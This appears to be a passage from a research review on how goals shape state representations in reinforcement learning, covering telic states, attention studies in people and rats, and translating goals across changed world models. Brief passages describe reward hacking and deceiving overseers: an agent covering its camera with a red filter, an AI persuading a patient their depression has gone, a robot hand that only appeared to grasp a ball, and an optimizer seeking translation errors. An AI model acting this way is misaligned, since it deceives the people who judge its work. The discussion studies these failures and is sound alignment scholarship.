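Amir and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with an agent in a corridor. It starts at position 0 and takes T = 30 random steps. Each step has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so the final position has mean 30μ and standard deviation √30 σ. The agent wants to finish in a region R, between 1 and 3, and to avoid a region L, between −3 and −1. For a rat, R might contain food and L a puff of air. What matters is the difference between the two probabilities:

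ΔP = P(R) − P(L)

With ε = 0.1, there are three telic states: S_R if ΔP is at least 0.1, S_L if it is at most −0.1, and S₀ in between. The default policy has μ = 0 and σ = 1. The agent's capacity is 1 bit per step, and the cost of a policy per step is

log₂(1/σ) + (σ² + μ² − 1)/(2 ln 2)

In the published account, the agent can at first reach both S_R and S_L. Then the centre of R moves from 2 to 2.5, which puts S_R out of reach. The algorithm adds an intermediate state. The agent adopts a policy with μ = 1.37 and σ = 1.15 in that state and can then reach S_R again.

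These results do not follow from the definitions. With R in its new place, between 1.5 and 3.5, the figures are:

| Policy | Mean final position | P(R) | P(L) | ΔP | Bits per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (μ = 0, σ = 1) | 0 | 0.131 | 0.136 | −0.005 | 0 |
| μ = 0.083, σ = 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.239 | 0.097 | 0.142 | 0.28 |
| Published intermediate (μ = 1.37, σ = 1.15) | 41.1 | about 10⁻⁹ | almost 0 | almost 0 | 1.38 |

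The policy in the second row is in S_R and uses little more than a quarter of the agent's capacity. The agent can therefore reach the moved target without an intermediate state. The move makes the goal slightly easier, because it takes R farther from L. The policy in S_R that needs the least capacity uses about 0.10 bits per step before the move and 0.07 after it.

The published intermediate policy takes the agent to about 41, far past the target, with about a one-in-a-billion chance of finishing in R. The policy also requires more information than the agent's capacity allows. The amount is 0.96 when measured in nats instead of bits, so confusing the units might explain the excess, but not the final position.

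Other readings of the example don't fix the problem. If the limit of 1 bit applied to all 30 steps together, the agent couldn't reach S_R even before the move, because doing so would take at least about 3 bits. If ε were above about 0.41, both the moved target and the original one would be out of reach. The formula printed for S_R also has its sign reversed, so it describes policies that favour L, and the calculations here use the definition of ΔP instead.

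The example therefore doesn't show that the algorithm is needed, but the definitions of telic states and telic distance don't depend on the example. Amir and colleagues also use the corridor to argue that finer distinctions generally make a representation more controllable. In the corridor, a smaller ε makes S_R easier to reach only because ε is also the margin by which the agent has to favour R. In general, a finer representation has more states to reach, though some of them may help the agent reach others.

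### Which facts does the agent need now?

Telic states don't represent the crossing or the signal, although the road example was meant to show that a pedestrian's states should include both. If the goal is to cross safely, each telic state consists of all distributions with the same probability of a safe crossing, so knowing the telic state doesn't tell the pedestrian whether the signal is green. To decide when to step out, the pedestrian needs to know which present facts affect the chance of crossing safely, and this depends on how traffic works as well as on the goal. Bisimulation identifies such facts, but it needs a set of states to start from.

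The comparison with Dharmakīrti's concepts has the same gap. The concept "cup" groups objects that a thirsty person can find in a room, whereas a telic state groups distributions over experiences by how well they satisfy thirst. A person couldn't identify the cups from this grouping alone.

Amir and colleagues describe how an agent could use telic states to choose its actions. At each step, the agent finds the distribution that makes its experience so far most likely and looks up that distribution's telic state. Its policy depends only on that telic state. But if every distribution is allowed, the distribution that makes an experience most likely gives that experience probability 1. The estimated telic state therefore records only how good the experience has been so far.

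In the coloured grid, two agents that had taken the same number of steps and earned the same reward would be in the same telic state, even if they were in opposite corners. A policy based only on the telic state would have to give them the same action probabilities, although one might need to go left and the other right. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that telic states are "not necessarily Markovian" and that acting on them may not be optimal. It would help if the policy also used the current observation, but the observation would then have to supply what the telic state leaves out.

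Experiences consist of observations and actions, so these are also fixed in advance, and a goal still can't depend on shape if the agent can't observe shape. Amir and colleagues concede that their approach "shifts the burden" from explaining states to explaining sensory and motor representations. They suggest that goals may shape these too, and cite research on motivated perception, in which what people want affects what they see. Evolution may likewise have tuned animals' senses to what they need. These processes could explain where observations come from over a lifetime or over generations, but they don't help an agent that must collect round objects now and can't detect roundness.

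### Choosing goals without circularity

Amir and colleagues also hope to explain where goals come from. If an agent's goal determines what it values, it seems circular to say that it chose the goal for its value. Some theories add a higher-level rule, such as balancing usefulness against the effort of computation. Amir and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why the agent has its particular measure of usefulness, or why the rule should weigh usefulness against computation but not against energy use or social consequences. A further rule to answer these questions would need its own justification, and so on without end.

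Their answer is to judge a goal by the telic states it creates. They argue that some properties of a representation, such as telic-controllability, are desirable whatever the goal is. At the start of a chess game, for instance, "checkmate the king" gives a player little guidance, because people can usually plan only a few moves ahead. Developing one's pieces and controlling the centre are more useful goals. They extend the argument to experiences that change what a person cares about. Someone might choose to become a parent, for example, for the way of seeing the world that it brings.

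The proposal explains why an agent with limited abilities might prefer manageable goals, but not why it has one goal rather than another. An agent that is indifferent to everything has a single telic state, which it can never fail to reach, so controllability alone would favour having no preferences. Amir and colleagues avoid this by trading controllability against the fineness of the representation, but deciding how much fineness is worth requires another preference.

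A goal and its opposite also have the same telic states. If a rat seeks food and avoids puffs of air, reversing all its preferences changes the order of the classes but not the classes themselves. Telic-controllability requires only that the agent can reach every class, including the worst, so it gives no reason to choose one goal over the other. In the chess example, controlling the centre is a good goal to choose partly because it helps to win, so the original goal still guides the choice. The algorithm likewise takes an existing goal as input and adds intermediate steps to it.

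### Long sequences and combined goals

Amir and colleagues predict that agents using telic states will learn some tasks faster than agents that learn features from reward. Suppose a rat gets food only after visiting several places in order, with a time limit between consecutive visits. An ordinary state would need to record which places the rat has visited and how long ago, and Amir and colleagues expect the number of states to grow exponentially. With telic states, all successful paths belong to one class, and the agent can ignore everything else about them. It could learn by replaying the experiences that matter most for the goal.

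The agent needs less memory than this suggests. Because the order is fixed, it only has to track the current stage and a timer, as in a reward machine. With ten places and limits of 20 steps, there are fewer than 200 combinations. Grouping the successful paths doesn't help an agent that has never completed one. It gives the agent no more information than a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, because a path that reaches nine places in time is in the same class as one that reaches none.

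The prediction also assumes that the rat has a detailed representation of its own goal. An agent that already knows the required places and time limits has an advantage over one that must discover them from occasional rewards. A fair experiment would give both agents the same description of the task, but nobody has yet run one on a large scale. The published examples are the two levers, the corridor, and an analysis of rats' choices.

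Amir and colleagues also suggest that an agent could solve new problems by interpolating between telic states it already knows how to reach. An example from Abel and Ho shows why this may not work. A rat knows how to collect a small blue piece of cheese on its way to a large piece, and how to collect a small pink piece on its way to the same large piece. If it averages the two routes, it may walk straight to the large piece and miss both small ones. To collect all three, it has to combine the goals first and then plan a new route.

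*Dual Goal Representations* (2025) proposes a method with stronger experimental support, but it only covers goals of reaching a particular state. It describes the goal state by how many steps away it is from every other state. This description provably contains enough information for an optimal policy, which telic states do not guarantee, and it improved performance on 20 tasks with either state readings or images as input. But it can't express a preference for getting coffee on the way to the park unless the state records whether the agent has had coffee.

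## Evidence from people and animals

When an animal's goal changes, it could keep the same features and change their weights, as an agent with successor features does. Or it could start to record different features, as we would expect if goals determine states, which is the idea behind telic states. These possibilities are hard to tell apart from behaviour, because a feature with a weight of zero has no effect on choices, just like a feature the animal never recorded. The difference should appear when the goal changes again, because an animal that has kept the feature only has to learn its new weight.

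### Inferring a rat's goal

Amir and colleagues illustrated their theory with data from an experiment in which rats sniffed an odour and then poked their noses into one of two wells for sugar water. One odour meant that only the left well would give a reward, another that only the right one would, and a third that either would. In each block of trials, one well gave more sugar water or gave it sooner than the other, and the rats had to discover which.

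The analysis treats the rat's goal as a weighted sum of three differences:

g = β₁(N_big − N_small) + β₂(N_short − N_long) + β₃(N_right − N_left)

Each N is the number of times one kind of event happened, such as a big reward, a short delay or a poke to the right. For each rat, Amir and colleagues found the weights that made g rise fastest per trial, with β₁² + β₂² + β₃² = 1. The weights on amount and delay were significantly larger for real rats than for simulated rats that chose at random, but the weight on side was not.

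This is plausible, but the researchers chose the three candidate features and fitted the weights to the same behaviour that the weights then describe. Because g is linear, the best weights are proportional to the average differences. If a rat's differences per trial are 0.3 for amount, 0.4 for delay and 0 for side, its weights are 0.6, 0.8 and 0, and g rises by 0.5 per trial. A rat with differences of 0.03, 0.04 and 0 gets the same weights, although it chooses almost at random and its g rises by only 0.05 per trial.

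The method also can't detect a preference that isn't on the list, such as repeating the last choice. Since g adds up a fixed score for each event, an ordinary reward function with three base features expresses the same goal. The analysis therefore assumes fixed features with adjustable weights, so it can't show that the rats' features depended on their goals. A stronger test would fit the weights on some sessions, predict the rats' choices in others, and compare those predictions with a standard reinforcement learning model's.

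### Attention to the relevant features

If objects vary in colour, shape and texture, with three possibilities for each, there are 27 kinds of object but only nine features. If the reward depends only on colour, just three of those features matter. Niv, Daniel and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning in Multidimensional Environments Relies on Attention Mechanisms*, proposed that the brain simplifies learning by keeping only the dimensions that help to predict reward. In their experiment, people had to learn by trial and error which dimensions mattered. The results suggested that a network of brain areas involved in controlling attention, including the intraparietal sulcus and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, helps to select those dimensions.

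Attention and learning also affect each other. In *Dynamic Interaction between Reinforcement Learning and Attention in Multidimensional Environments*, Leong, Radulescu and colleagues (2017) studied 25 people and found that attention restricted learning to certain dimensions, and that learned values drew attention to particular features.

*A hierarchical reinforcement learning model explains individual differences in attentional set shifting* turns this into a simple model. It applies to a standard psychological test in which people learn that one dimension of a stimulus predicts success, and later have to switch to another. The model learns a value v for each feature and an amount of attention a for each dimension. With two dimensions, the value of a stimulus is

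V = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂

The model gives more attention to dimensions whose feature values have predicted outcomes well, and it accurately described choices in two independent samples. It keeps every feature and changes only the attention weights. But these weights also affect how fast the model learns. If colour has 0.9 of the attention and shape has 0.1, and learning is proportional to attention, the same prediction error changes a colour's value nine times as much as a shape's. When shape starts to matter, the learner has therefore learned little about the values of shapes, even though it represented shape all along. So slow adaptation to a new goal doesn't prove that the learner had dropped a feature.

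Rats seem to learn in a similar way. In *Animal Learning in a Multidimensional Discrimination Task*, Aluisi, Rubinchik and Morris (2018) combined places, odours and visual cues, varied them independently, and explained the rats' learning by attention to particular dimensions. *Abstract rule learning promotes cognitive flexibility in complex environments across species* uses a stronger version of this idea, reducing a task with four dimensions to the one dimension that matters for the rat's current strategy.

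People may also use more than one method. *Learning what is relevant for rewards via value-based serial hypothesis testing* reports that people tended to test one rule at a time when the instructions said that few dimensions mattered, and relied more on learning a value for each feature when more dimensions mattered. Testing a rule such as "red ones win" looks like choosing a feature, while learning many values looks like adjusting weights, so which of these people do may depend on the task. In all these experiments, though, the researchers built the stimuli from a few obvious dimensions and participants only had to select among them, which is easier than discovering a new feature.

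### Reaching a goal as a reward in itself

A learner's goal can also affect how rewarding an outcome is. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, analysed data from 800 people who had learned to choose between paired symbols. In some pairs, the better symbol gave 10 points 75% of the time and the worse one gave 10 points 25% of the time. In others, the chances were the same but the prize was 1 point. People later chose between the worse symbol from a 10-point pair, worth 2.5 points on average, and the better symbol from a 1-point pair, worth 0.75. They chose the more valuable symbol only 42% of the time.

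Molinaro and Collins propose that people find it rewarding to get the best outcome available, in addition to the points themselves:

reward = ω × (goal reached) + (1 − ω) × points

Here "goal reached" is 1 or 0, and ω averaged 0.56. Suppose we divide the points by 10 to put both parts on the same scale. Winning 10 points then gives a reward of 1, and winning 1 point gives 0.56 + 0.44 × 0.1, or about 0.60. The symbol that wins 1 point 75% of the time is worth about 0.45, compared with 0.25 for the one that wins 10 points 25% of the time, so the model predicts the mistake people made.

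The main alternative, range adaptation, predicts it too. According to this theory, people rescale each outcome so that the worst one available counts as 0 and the best as 1. The goal-based model best described about 34% of participants, compared with 19% for range adaptation, and simpler or hybrid models best described the rest. Molinaro and Collins then ran a new experiment with 50 people to separate the two theories. The goal-based model described choices better in both this experiment and a replication.

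In this model, reward is a weighted sum of two features. The weight ω was higher when people saw each pair in a separate block (0.59) than when the pairs were mixed (0.52), and higher when they also learned what the other symbol would have given (0.60) than when they didn't (0.53). The weights change while the features stay fixed, but the feature "goal reached" stays fixed only because the learner reassesses which outcomes count as success. For example, one point is a success when the alternative is 0 but a failure when the alternative is 10.

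### Abstract images as goals

*Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2026) examines how people recognize success. On each trial, participants saw one of six pictures and pressed one of three keys. Each picture had one correct key, which they had to learn by trial and error over 12 presentations. In "points" blocks, the feedback was "+1" for a correct response and "+0" for a wrong one. In "goals" blocks, the feedback was one of two abstract images, which had been shown at the start of the trial with the labels "Goal" and "Nongoal". Participants had to remember which was which. When the goal image appeared as feedback, they pressed another key to "collect" it, which let the researchers check that they had recognized it.

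Molinaro and Collins suggest that people at first keep the goal in working memory, which can hold only a little information at a time. This leaves less capacity for learning the keys. If the goals are consistent, people gradually replace the images with a simple rule, such as "all goal images are purple", which they can store in long-term memory and apply automatically. Molinaro and Collins call this rule a compressed reward function.

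Experiment 1, with 54 people, varied the number of pairs of goal and non-goal images in a block from one to four. Only one pair mattered on each trial, and its labels appeared at the start, so nobody needed to remember the others. Accuracy still fell as the number of pairs increased, by an estimated 11 percentage points from one pair to four in the fitted model. People also learned less well from a single pair than from points, by 0.41 standard deviations (Cohen's d). They recognized the goal images about equally well in every condition, so the extra pairs seem to have interfered with learning the keys. However, participants might have confused the images from different trials.

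Experiment 2 tested this explanation with the number of images held constant. It used eight figures that differed in shape, colour and fill. In "compressible" blocks, one feature separated the goals from the non-goals. For example, all the goals might be filled. In "incompressible" blocks, people needed all three features to tell them apart. For example, the goals might be a filled orange diamond, a filled green circle, an empty green diamond and an empty orange circle. The 51 participants were about 8 percentage points more accurate in the compressible blocks (d = 0.54), although each figure appeared equally often in both types of block.

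The incompressible rule is also hard because no weighted sum of the features can represent it. Two of its four goal figures are full, two are orange and two are diamonds, and the same is true of the four non-goals. The best weighted sum therefore gives every figure a reward of 0.5, as with "red and round, or blue and square" in the coloured grid. A learner with fixed features for shape, colour and fill would also find the compressible blocks easier, because it would only have to put its weight on the right feature. The experiment supports the idea that people use a few simple features to recognize success, but it doesn't show that they change those features when the goal changes.

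People were also much better at recognizing the goal figures in the compressible blocks (d = 1.40), which complicates the result. If they mistook a goal for a non-goal, they would learn the wrong thing about the key they had just pressed. Molinaro and Collins found no significant correlation (0.17) between the differences in recognition and in learning, but with 51 people, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as about 0.4. They have stronger evidence from another analysis, in which the advantage remained after they controlled for recognition errors the last time the same picture had appeared. These errors predicted worse choices, so they may account for part of the difference.

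### Four control experiments

Four more experiments tested other explanations. Molinaro and Collins (2025), a preprint of the same paper, gives the results in detail:

| Experiment | People | Goal images | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | New pair on every trial | 67% (points: 80%) |
| 4 | 93 | Same pair throughout | 77% (points: 80%) |
| 5 | 51 | Same pair on 75%, 50% or 25% of trials, new pairs otherwise | 66%, 61% and 64% |
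| 6 | 51 | One pair with consistent labels, two pairs with consistent labels, or one pair whose labels often swapped | 62%, 61% and 55% |

In Experiment 3, people made the right decision about whether to collect an image 95% of the time, so failures of recognition can't easily explain the 13-point gap. In Experiment 4, which used a single pair throughout, the gap shrank to 3 points and was no longer significant by the last two presentations of each picture. People also came to like the goal image more than the non-goal image.

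Repetition alone is unlikely to explain this improvement, because in Experiment 5 repeating a pair more often had no consistent benefit when many other pairs were also in use. In Experiment 6, people did worse when an image was sometimes the goal and sometimes the non-goal, even though labels at the start of every trial told them which it was. They evidently carried over what they had learned about the image on earlier trials. An agent that received a new reward function on each trial and applied it perfectly would not have done worse.

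### How the models explain slower learning

Molinaro and Collins also fitted reinforcement learning models to the choices in the first two experiments. The models learn a value for pressing key a in response to picture s:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α determines how much each reward r changes the value. A first reward raises a value from 0.33 to 0.67 with α = 0.5, but only to 0.50 with α = 0.25. Among models that let one mechanism differ between conditions, those with different learning rates fitted best. They fitted better than models in which people learned equally well but chose more randomly.

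In another version of the model, the learning rate depended on how fast people collected their rewards, as a measure of how easily they recognized success. The slower they were, the less they learned from each outcome. This model fitted about as well as one with separate learning rates in Experiment 1, and better in Experiment 2. Speed in choosing the original key was a worse predictor, so differences in people's general speed don't alone explain the result.

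The models take the reward as an input and leave out how people create a rule from examples. The link with speed is only a correlation. As Molinaro and Collins acknowledge, people who have learned the right key may expect a goal image and so collect it faster. Their participants were undergraduates at one university, and the goals were much simpler than most everyday goals.

If the explanation is right, people learn which features to use for recognizing success. But the simplified rule is still a reward function, and it helps because it stays stable. The results are therefore consistent with learned features, but they do not show that people can do without a reward function. The experiments also did not test whether a goal changes how people represent the situation in which they act, because the correct key for a picture never depended on the goal image. A further experiment could test whether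 people lose features by rewarding full figures for a while and then purple ones. People who had stopped recording colour should do worse than those who had kept track of it.

### Maps in the brain

Brain recordings can show whether a representation keeps information that the current goal makes irrelevant. Muhle-Karbe, Sheahan and colleagues (2023), in *Goal-seeking compresses neural codes for space in the human hippocampus*, scanned 27 people as they moved a figure through four rooms on a screen, arranged in a two-by-two grid. Each room had a boulder, and two of the boulders hid rewards. At the start of each trial, a picture of food indicated whether the rewarded rooms were side by side or one above the other. People who found a reward in the south-west room should then go east if the rewarded rooms were side by side, and north if one was above the other. Over 96 trials in the scanner, their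 first choice of direction was right about 75% of the time once they had settled into the task.

In the hippocampus and orbitofrontal cortex, activity patterns for two rooms were more alike when the cue linked those rooms. After a vertical cue, for example, the patterns for the north and south rooms became more similar. This compression did not occur before people reached the first boulder, when they couldn't yet know where to go. People with more compression in the hippocampus made more correct first choices (r = 0.43).

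Meanwhile, activity in the parietal and prefrontal cortex still reflected the actual layout of the rooms, so the brain as a whole didn't discard the layout when a goal made part of it less important. Even the compressed patterns may not have lost any information. Muhle-Karbe and colleagues reproduced them with a model in which cells on a single map respond to both the current location and the places a person intends to visit. If both locations count equally, the model produces the same pattern for someone in the north room heading south as for someone in the south room heading north, although the map itself hasn't changed.

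*Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* (Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence for a stable map. The researchers recorded 1,861 neurons in the hippocampus of nine rats. The rats ran along a straight track to collect water at both ends and at a well in between, whose location changed from block to block. The researchers then estimated each rat's position from its neural activity. A single decoder for all blocks had an average error of 12.6 centimetres, and separate decoders for each block averaged 12.7 centimetres, so the map hardly depended on the goal.

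However, about 40% of the neurons with stable spatial responses fired more or less strongly when the middle goal changed. Across the whole population, this goal signal was largely independent of the position signal and much smaller, accounting for about 5% of the variation in activity, compared with 40% for position. When Golipour and colleagues silenced the nucleus reuniens, a part of the thalamus that connects the prefrontal cortex with the hippocampus, the goal signal became weaker but the neurons still coded for position.

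The two studies differ in species, task and method. A brain scan averages over many neurons, so it can't easily distinguish a distorted map from a stable map with an added goal signal. The rats also ran on a straight track, where they passed through the same places whatever the goal, so they had little reason to reorganize their map. *Insensitivity of Place Cells to the Value of Spatial Goals* describes earlier evidence as mixed, with some studies finding no response to goals in the hippocampus and others finding that cells' preferred locations shift towards goals.

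Amir and colleagues cite the compression of maps as evidence for telic states. They predict that experiences that serve the same goal will produce increasingly similar activity at more conceptual levels of processing, though they call their predictions about the brain speculative. The similar activity for linked rooms in the orbitofrontal cortex fits this prediction. But the prefrontal cortex still represents the layout, and the rats' sense of position remains stable, which suggests that the brain adds information about the goal to a description that it can reuse when the goal changes.

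## Keeping a goal when its features change

Keeping features fixed also lets a goal stated in terms of them keep its meaning. A reward function only assigns values to particular features. If learning replaces those features, the function no longer applies, and the agent has to translate it into the new ones. The strongest reason for holding features fixed is that several translations often fit everything the agent has experienced.

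### Two translations of "red"

Suppose the agent in the coloured grid replaces its feature "red" with a learned feature m, the average of an object's redness (1 or 0) and its brightness (from 0 to 1). So far, every red object has had a brightness of 0.8 and every blue one a brightness of 0.2, so m is 0.9 for red objects and 0.1 for blue ones. "Collect red objects" could become "collect objects with m above 0.5" or "collect objects with m above 0.7". Both rules give the right reward for every object the agent has met. But a dark red object with a brightness of 0.2 has an m of 0.6, so it would earn a reward of 1 under the first rule and 0 under the second.

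Refitting the weights by least squares gives a third answer. The line 1.25m − 0.125 matches all the old rewards perfectly and gives the dark red object 0.625. But brightness and colour had always varied together, so the perfect fit doesn't show that the reward lies in the span of the features. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) gives lying in that span as the condition for recovering the reward exactly.

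The feature m has also lost information. A red object with a brightness of 0 and a blue one with a brightness of 1 both have m = 0.5, so no rule based on m alone can separate them. If the agent also has a feature b for brightness, the problem disappears, because redness equals 2m − b. A weight of 1 on "red" becomes a weight of 2 on m and −1 on b. In general, if a matrix C turns the new features into the old ones, then

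w·φ_old = w·(Cφ_new) = (Cᵀw)·φ_new

and the new task weights are Cᵀw. Updating stored successor features without further learning required the opposite, that every new feature be a weighted sum of old ones. An agent can therefore add features without endangering its goal, as long as it can still compute the old ones.

Abel and Ho count two utility functions as the same goal if they rank the options in the same order, just as "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" have the same meaning. By this test, the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 express the same goal unless the world contains dark red objects.

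### De Blanc's map between models

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) presents an early method for automatically translating an agent's goals when its ontology, or model of what its environment contains, changes. In de Blanc's example, an agent uses classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, and it can't plan until it reinterprets its goal.

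The method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. Each model has a table Tᵃ of transition probabilities for every action a, and a table O of the probability of each observation in each state. The actions and observations are the same in the old model (0) and the new one (1). A map f gives, for each new state, a probability distribution over old states, and a second map g goes from old states to new ones. The program chooses both to minimize

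Σₐ D(T₁ᵃ‖gT₀ᵃf) + D(O₁‖O₀f) + Σₐ D(T₀ᵃ‖fT₁ᵃg) + D(O₀‖O₁g)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of each table. The first term compares two ways of predicting what an action does in the new model. One uses the new model directly. The other translates the state into the old model, takes the action there and translates the result back. The remaining terms do the same for observations and for the opposite direction. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to.

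In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares and then discovers that there are five. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the program, with the utilities that follow for this goal and for another one, standing in the third square:

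| New square | Old square it maps to | Utility, "right end" | Utility, "third square" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal is preserved, partly because the right end looks different from everywhere else. The other goal is ambiguous. The old third square was both third from the left and next to the right end, but in the longer corridor these are different squares, and the dynamics don't show which one the designer meant. The map favours the square next to the end, so an agent whose designer meant "third from the left" would stand in the wrong place.

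The search also found several local optima, and an agent that stopped at a different one could end up with different utilities. De Blanc remarks that mapping from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true of the end squares, but the middle square of the five maps back to itself with a probability of only 0.276.

Sometimes the best map isn't unique, even in principle. Suppose a coin lies in a sealed box that nobody will ever open, and the goal is for the coin to show heads. "Heads" and "tails" have the same dynamics and lead to the same observations, so a map that swaps them scores as well as one that doesn't. The agent could therefore end up with the opposite goal.

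De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. For the coloured grid, a map from a model with 1,600 states to one with 400 would have 640,000 entries. But more computing power wouldn't solve the problem. The article *ontology identification* describes an imaginary machine with unlimited computing power and the apparently simple goal of making diamonds, and argues that writing a utility function that identifies diamond would likely still be difficult.

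### The pointers problem

De Blanc's agent has its own utility function written down, but an agent that serves a person has to work with values that depend on the person's model of the world, which the agent can't inspect. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* describes this difficulty. People care about hidden variables, such as trees, friends and the happiness of strangers, rather than the observations from which they infer them. For example, they want others to be happy, not merely to look happy. Some hidden variables may correspond to nothing in the world, so it is unclear what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts.

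Asking people to rank pictures of possible worlds won't reliably reveal such values. If they rank worlds low when the news shows mass graves, but not when the killings appear in no picture, the AI may learn that they object only to killings that make the news. The AI could ask them to rank its actions instead, but then they have to predict the consequences themselves, which may require concepts they lack. A premodern person, for example, may have no concept that fits genetic engineering. Wentworth describes a dilemma in which the AI will predict badly if it uses the person's model, but a better model may not contain the things the person values.

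The ghosts are perhaps the least worrying part. Most of what people value, such as their families' safety, doesn't depend on ghosts, and a good model of a person would include how they would react to learning that ghosts don't exist. This reasoning is weaker for someone whose whole morality rests on keeping their ancestors' ghosts content. They might not trust their own first reaction to the news, so an AI that predicted it correctly still wouldn't know what to do for them.

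Depression is a more realistic case. Many psychologists regard it as a set of symptoms that reinforce one another, rather than a single underlying condition. An AI that models only the symptoms could still help a patient who wants to be free of "depression". To do so, it needs estimates of the patient's condition that the patient has reason to believe are accurate, much as patients trust a good psychiatrist to judge their condition better than they can. Matching the patient's own estimates would not be enough, because the AI could then succeed by persuading the patient that the depression had gone. Relying on estimates the patient has reason to believe seems to be the more promising answer, although patients can be wrong about whom to trust.

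### When a translation must exist

Some hidden variables have to appear, in some form, in any model that fully explains the observations. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved when this is so for two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Suppose a person and an AI make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each uses a hidden variable to explain the link between the two, so that anyone who knows its value learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁. The person's variable is then guaranteed to be a function of the AI's, whichever variable the AI uses, if and only if the person's variable can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

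The condition is sufficient because anything that can be learned from either X₁ or X₂ alone must be contained in whatever explains the link between them. It is necessary because the AI could have used either X₁ or X₂ as its hidden variable.

Temperature approximately meets the condition. It can be estimated from any sizeable chunk of a gas in equilibrium, and distant chunks are nearly independent once the temperature is known. De Blanc's temperature goal should therefore survive the change of physics if both theories predict the gas's behaviour equally well. A goal about the path of one atom might not.

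The theorem also holds approximately when its conditions are slightly violated. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias and two batches of 1,000 flips. Either batch is nearly always enough to tell which side came up more often in the other, with 0.058 bits of uncertainty remaining on average. Someone who knows the bias therefore has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often.

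In the coloured grid, let X₁ and X₂ be the left and right halves of an object. Both halves show its colour, so any variable that fully explains why they match must determine whether the object is red. The feature m doesn't fully explain the match, because an agent that knows m = 0.5 and sees that one half is dark red can still infer that the other half is too. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an agent that has only m, or any agent whose features leave out part of what connects the observations, as compact features and features learned from reward often do. Suitable variables also don't always exist, and where they do, someone still has to find the translation.

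The formula Cᵀw reappears in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, where Lang and Forré (2025) assume that a person values a weighted sum of features but gives feedback based on the features they believe are present. In one earlier experiment, people watching a video approved of a robot hand that appeared to grasp a ball but was only in front of it. An AI with an accurate model of their beliefs could learn from their approval that they valued grasping.

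Lang and Forré proved that the AI's features can represent the person's values and feedback if a single linear map turns the AI's features into the person's features, both as they are and as the person believes them to be. The feedback may still fit several goals. In their example of a hand pressing a button in a two-by-two grid, the feedback identifies the right goal if the AI assumes that the scene's orientation doesn't matter, but otherwise fits several. The work is theoretical, so it is unknown how well such maps fit real people.

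The evidence is better for linear translation between language models. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fitted linear maps between the internal features of three models from different families, using only neutral text. They then used the transpose of a map, as in the formula above, to transfer scores for truthfulness and positive sentiment. The transferred scores kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own scores. For example, if the receiving model's own score ranked a true answer above a false one 90% of the time, the transferred score would do so 82–86% of the time.

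Directions for pushing a model towards a concept generally lost more of their effect. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) also transferred both kinds of direction between models of different sizes. These results are encouraging, but the experiments didn't test an agent that maximizes a translated score. Such an agent may seek out cases where the translation is wrong.

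### Practical safeguards

Sensors often stay the same when a model changes, so a reward defined on sensor readings needs no translation. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory. Readings are only a proxy for what people want, and the agent may manipulate them. An agent that earns reward for seeing red could put a red filter over its camera. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) avoids such self-deception by defining utility on the agent's learned model of the environment, using specifications that match objects in that model. But if the model changes, someone has to check that the specifications still match.

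A person could look at the dark red object and say whether it counts. This preserves what the person intended even in cases nobody foresaw, provided they can see what happened, but it takes their time. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained agents on people's choices between one-second clips. A simulated walker had learned to walk on one leg with a reward written by hand, and it learned to use both from 200 comparisons. The method stores the clips along with the choices, so a network with new features could learn from the same comparisons. But if none of the clips includes a dark red object, the network can't learn from them whether one counts.

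The agent can save people time by asking only when it is uncertain. For example, it could keep both thresholds and ask about an object only when they disagree. Lee and colleagues used three reward networks and tried choosing questions by the networks' disagreement or uncertainty. On a four-legged robot, this worked better than choosing questions at random, but it made no difference on simpler tasks. Asking only when there is disagreement also fails if all the candidate translations make the same mistake.

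Changing the reward function also leaves outdated rewards in the agent's stored experience. Lee and colleagues recompute all of these rewards whenever the reward model changes, which significantly improved learning on the four-legged robot. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise found that performance suffered when low-quality data kept its initial rewards of zero. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) also recomputes stored rewards, with preferences from a language model.

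Relabelling requires the agent to keep its observations and process them again. With a million stored steps and 100 updates, it has to compute 100 million rewards. In return, the agent learns from one consistent reward function, though not necessarily the original one. If the new model has learned the wrong threshold, relabelling applies it to the agent's whole memory.

Freezing the reward features protects the goal more directly. The agent keeps its old detector for "red", uses it only to compute rewards, and continues to learn its value features. The dark red object then earns a reward of 1 without any translation, and changes to the value features don't alter what the agent is trying to achieve. But mistakes in the reward features become permanent, including any reliance on features that merely accompany what people want. The old detector may also stop working if someone replaces the camera.

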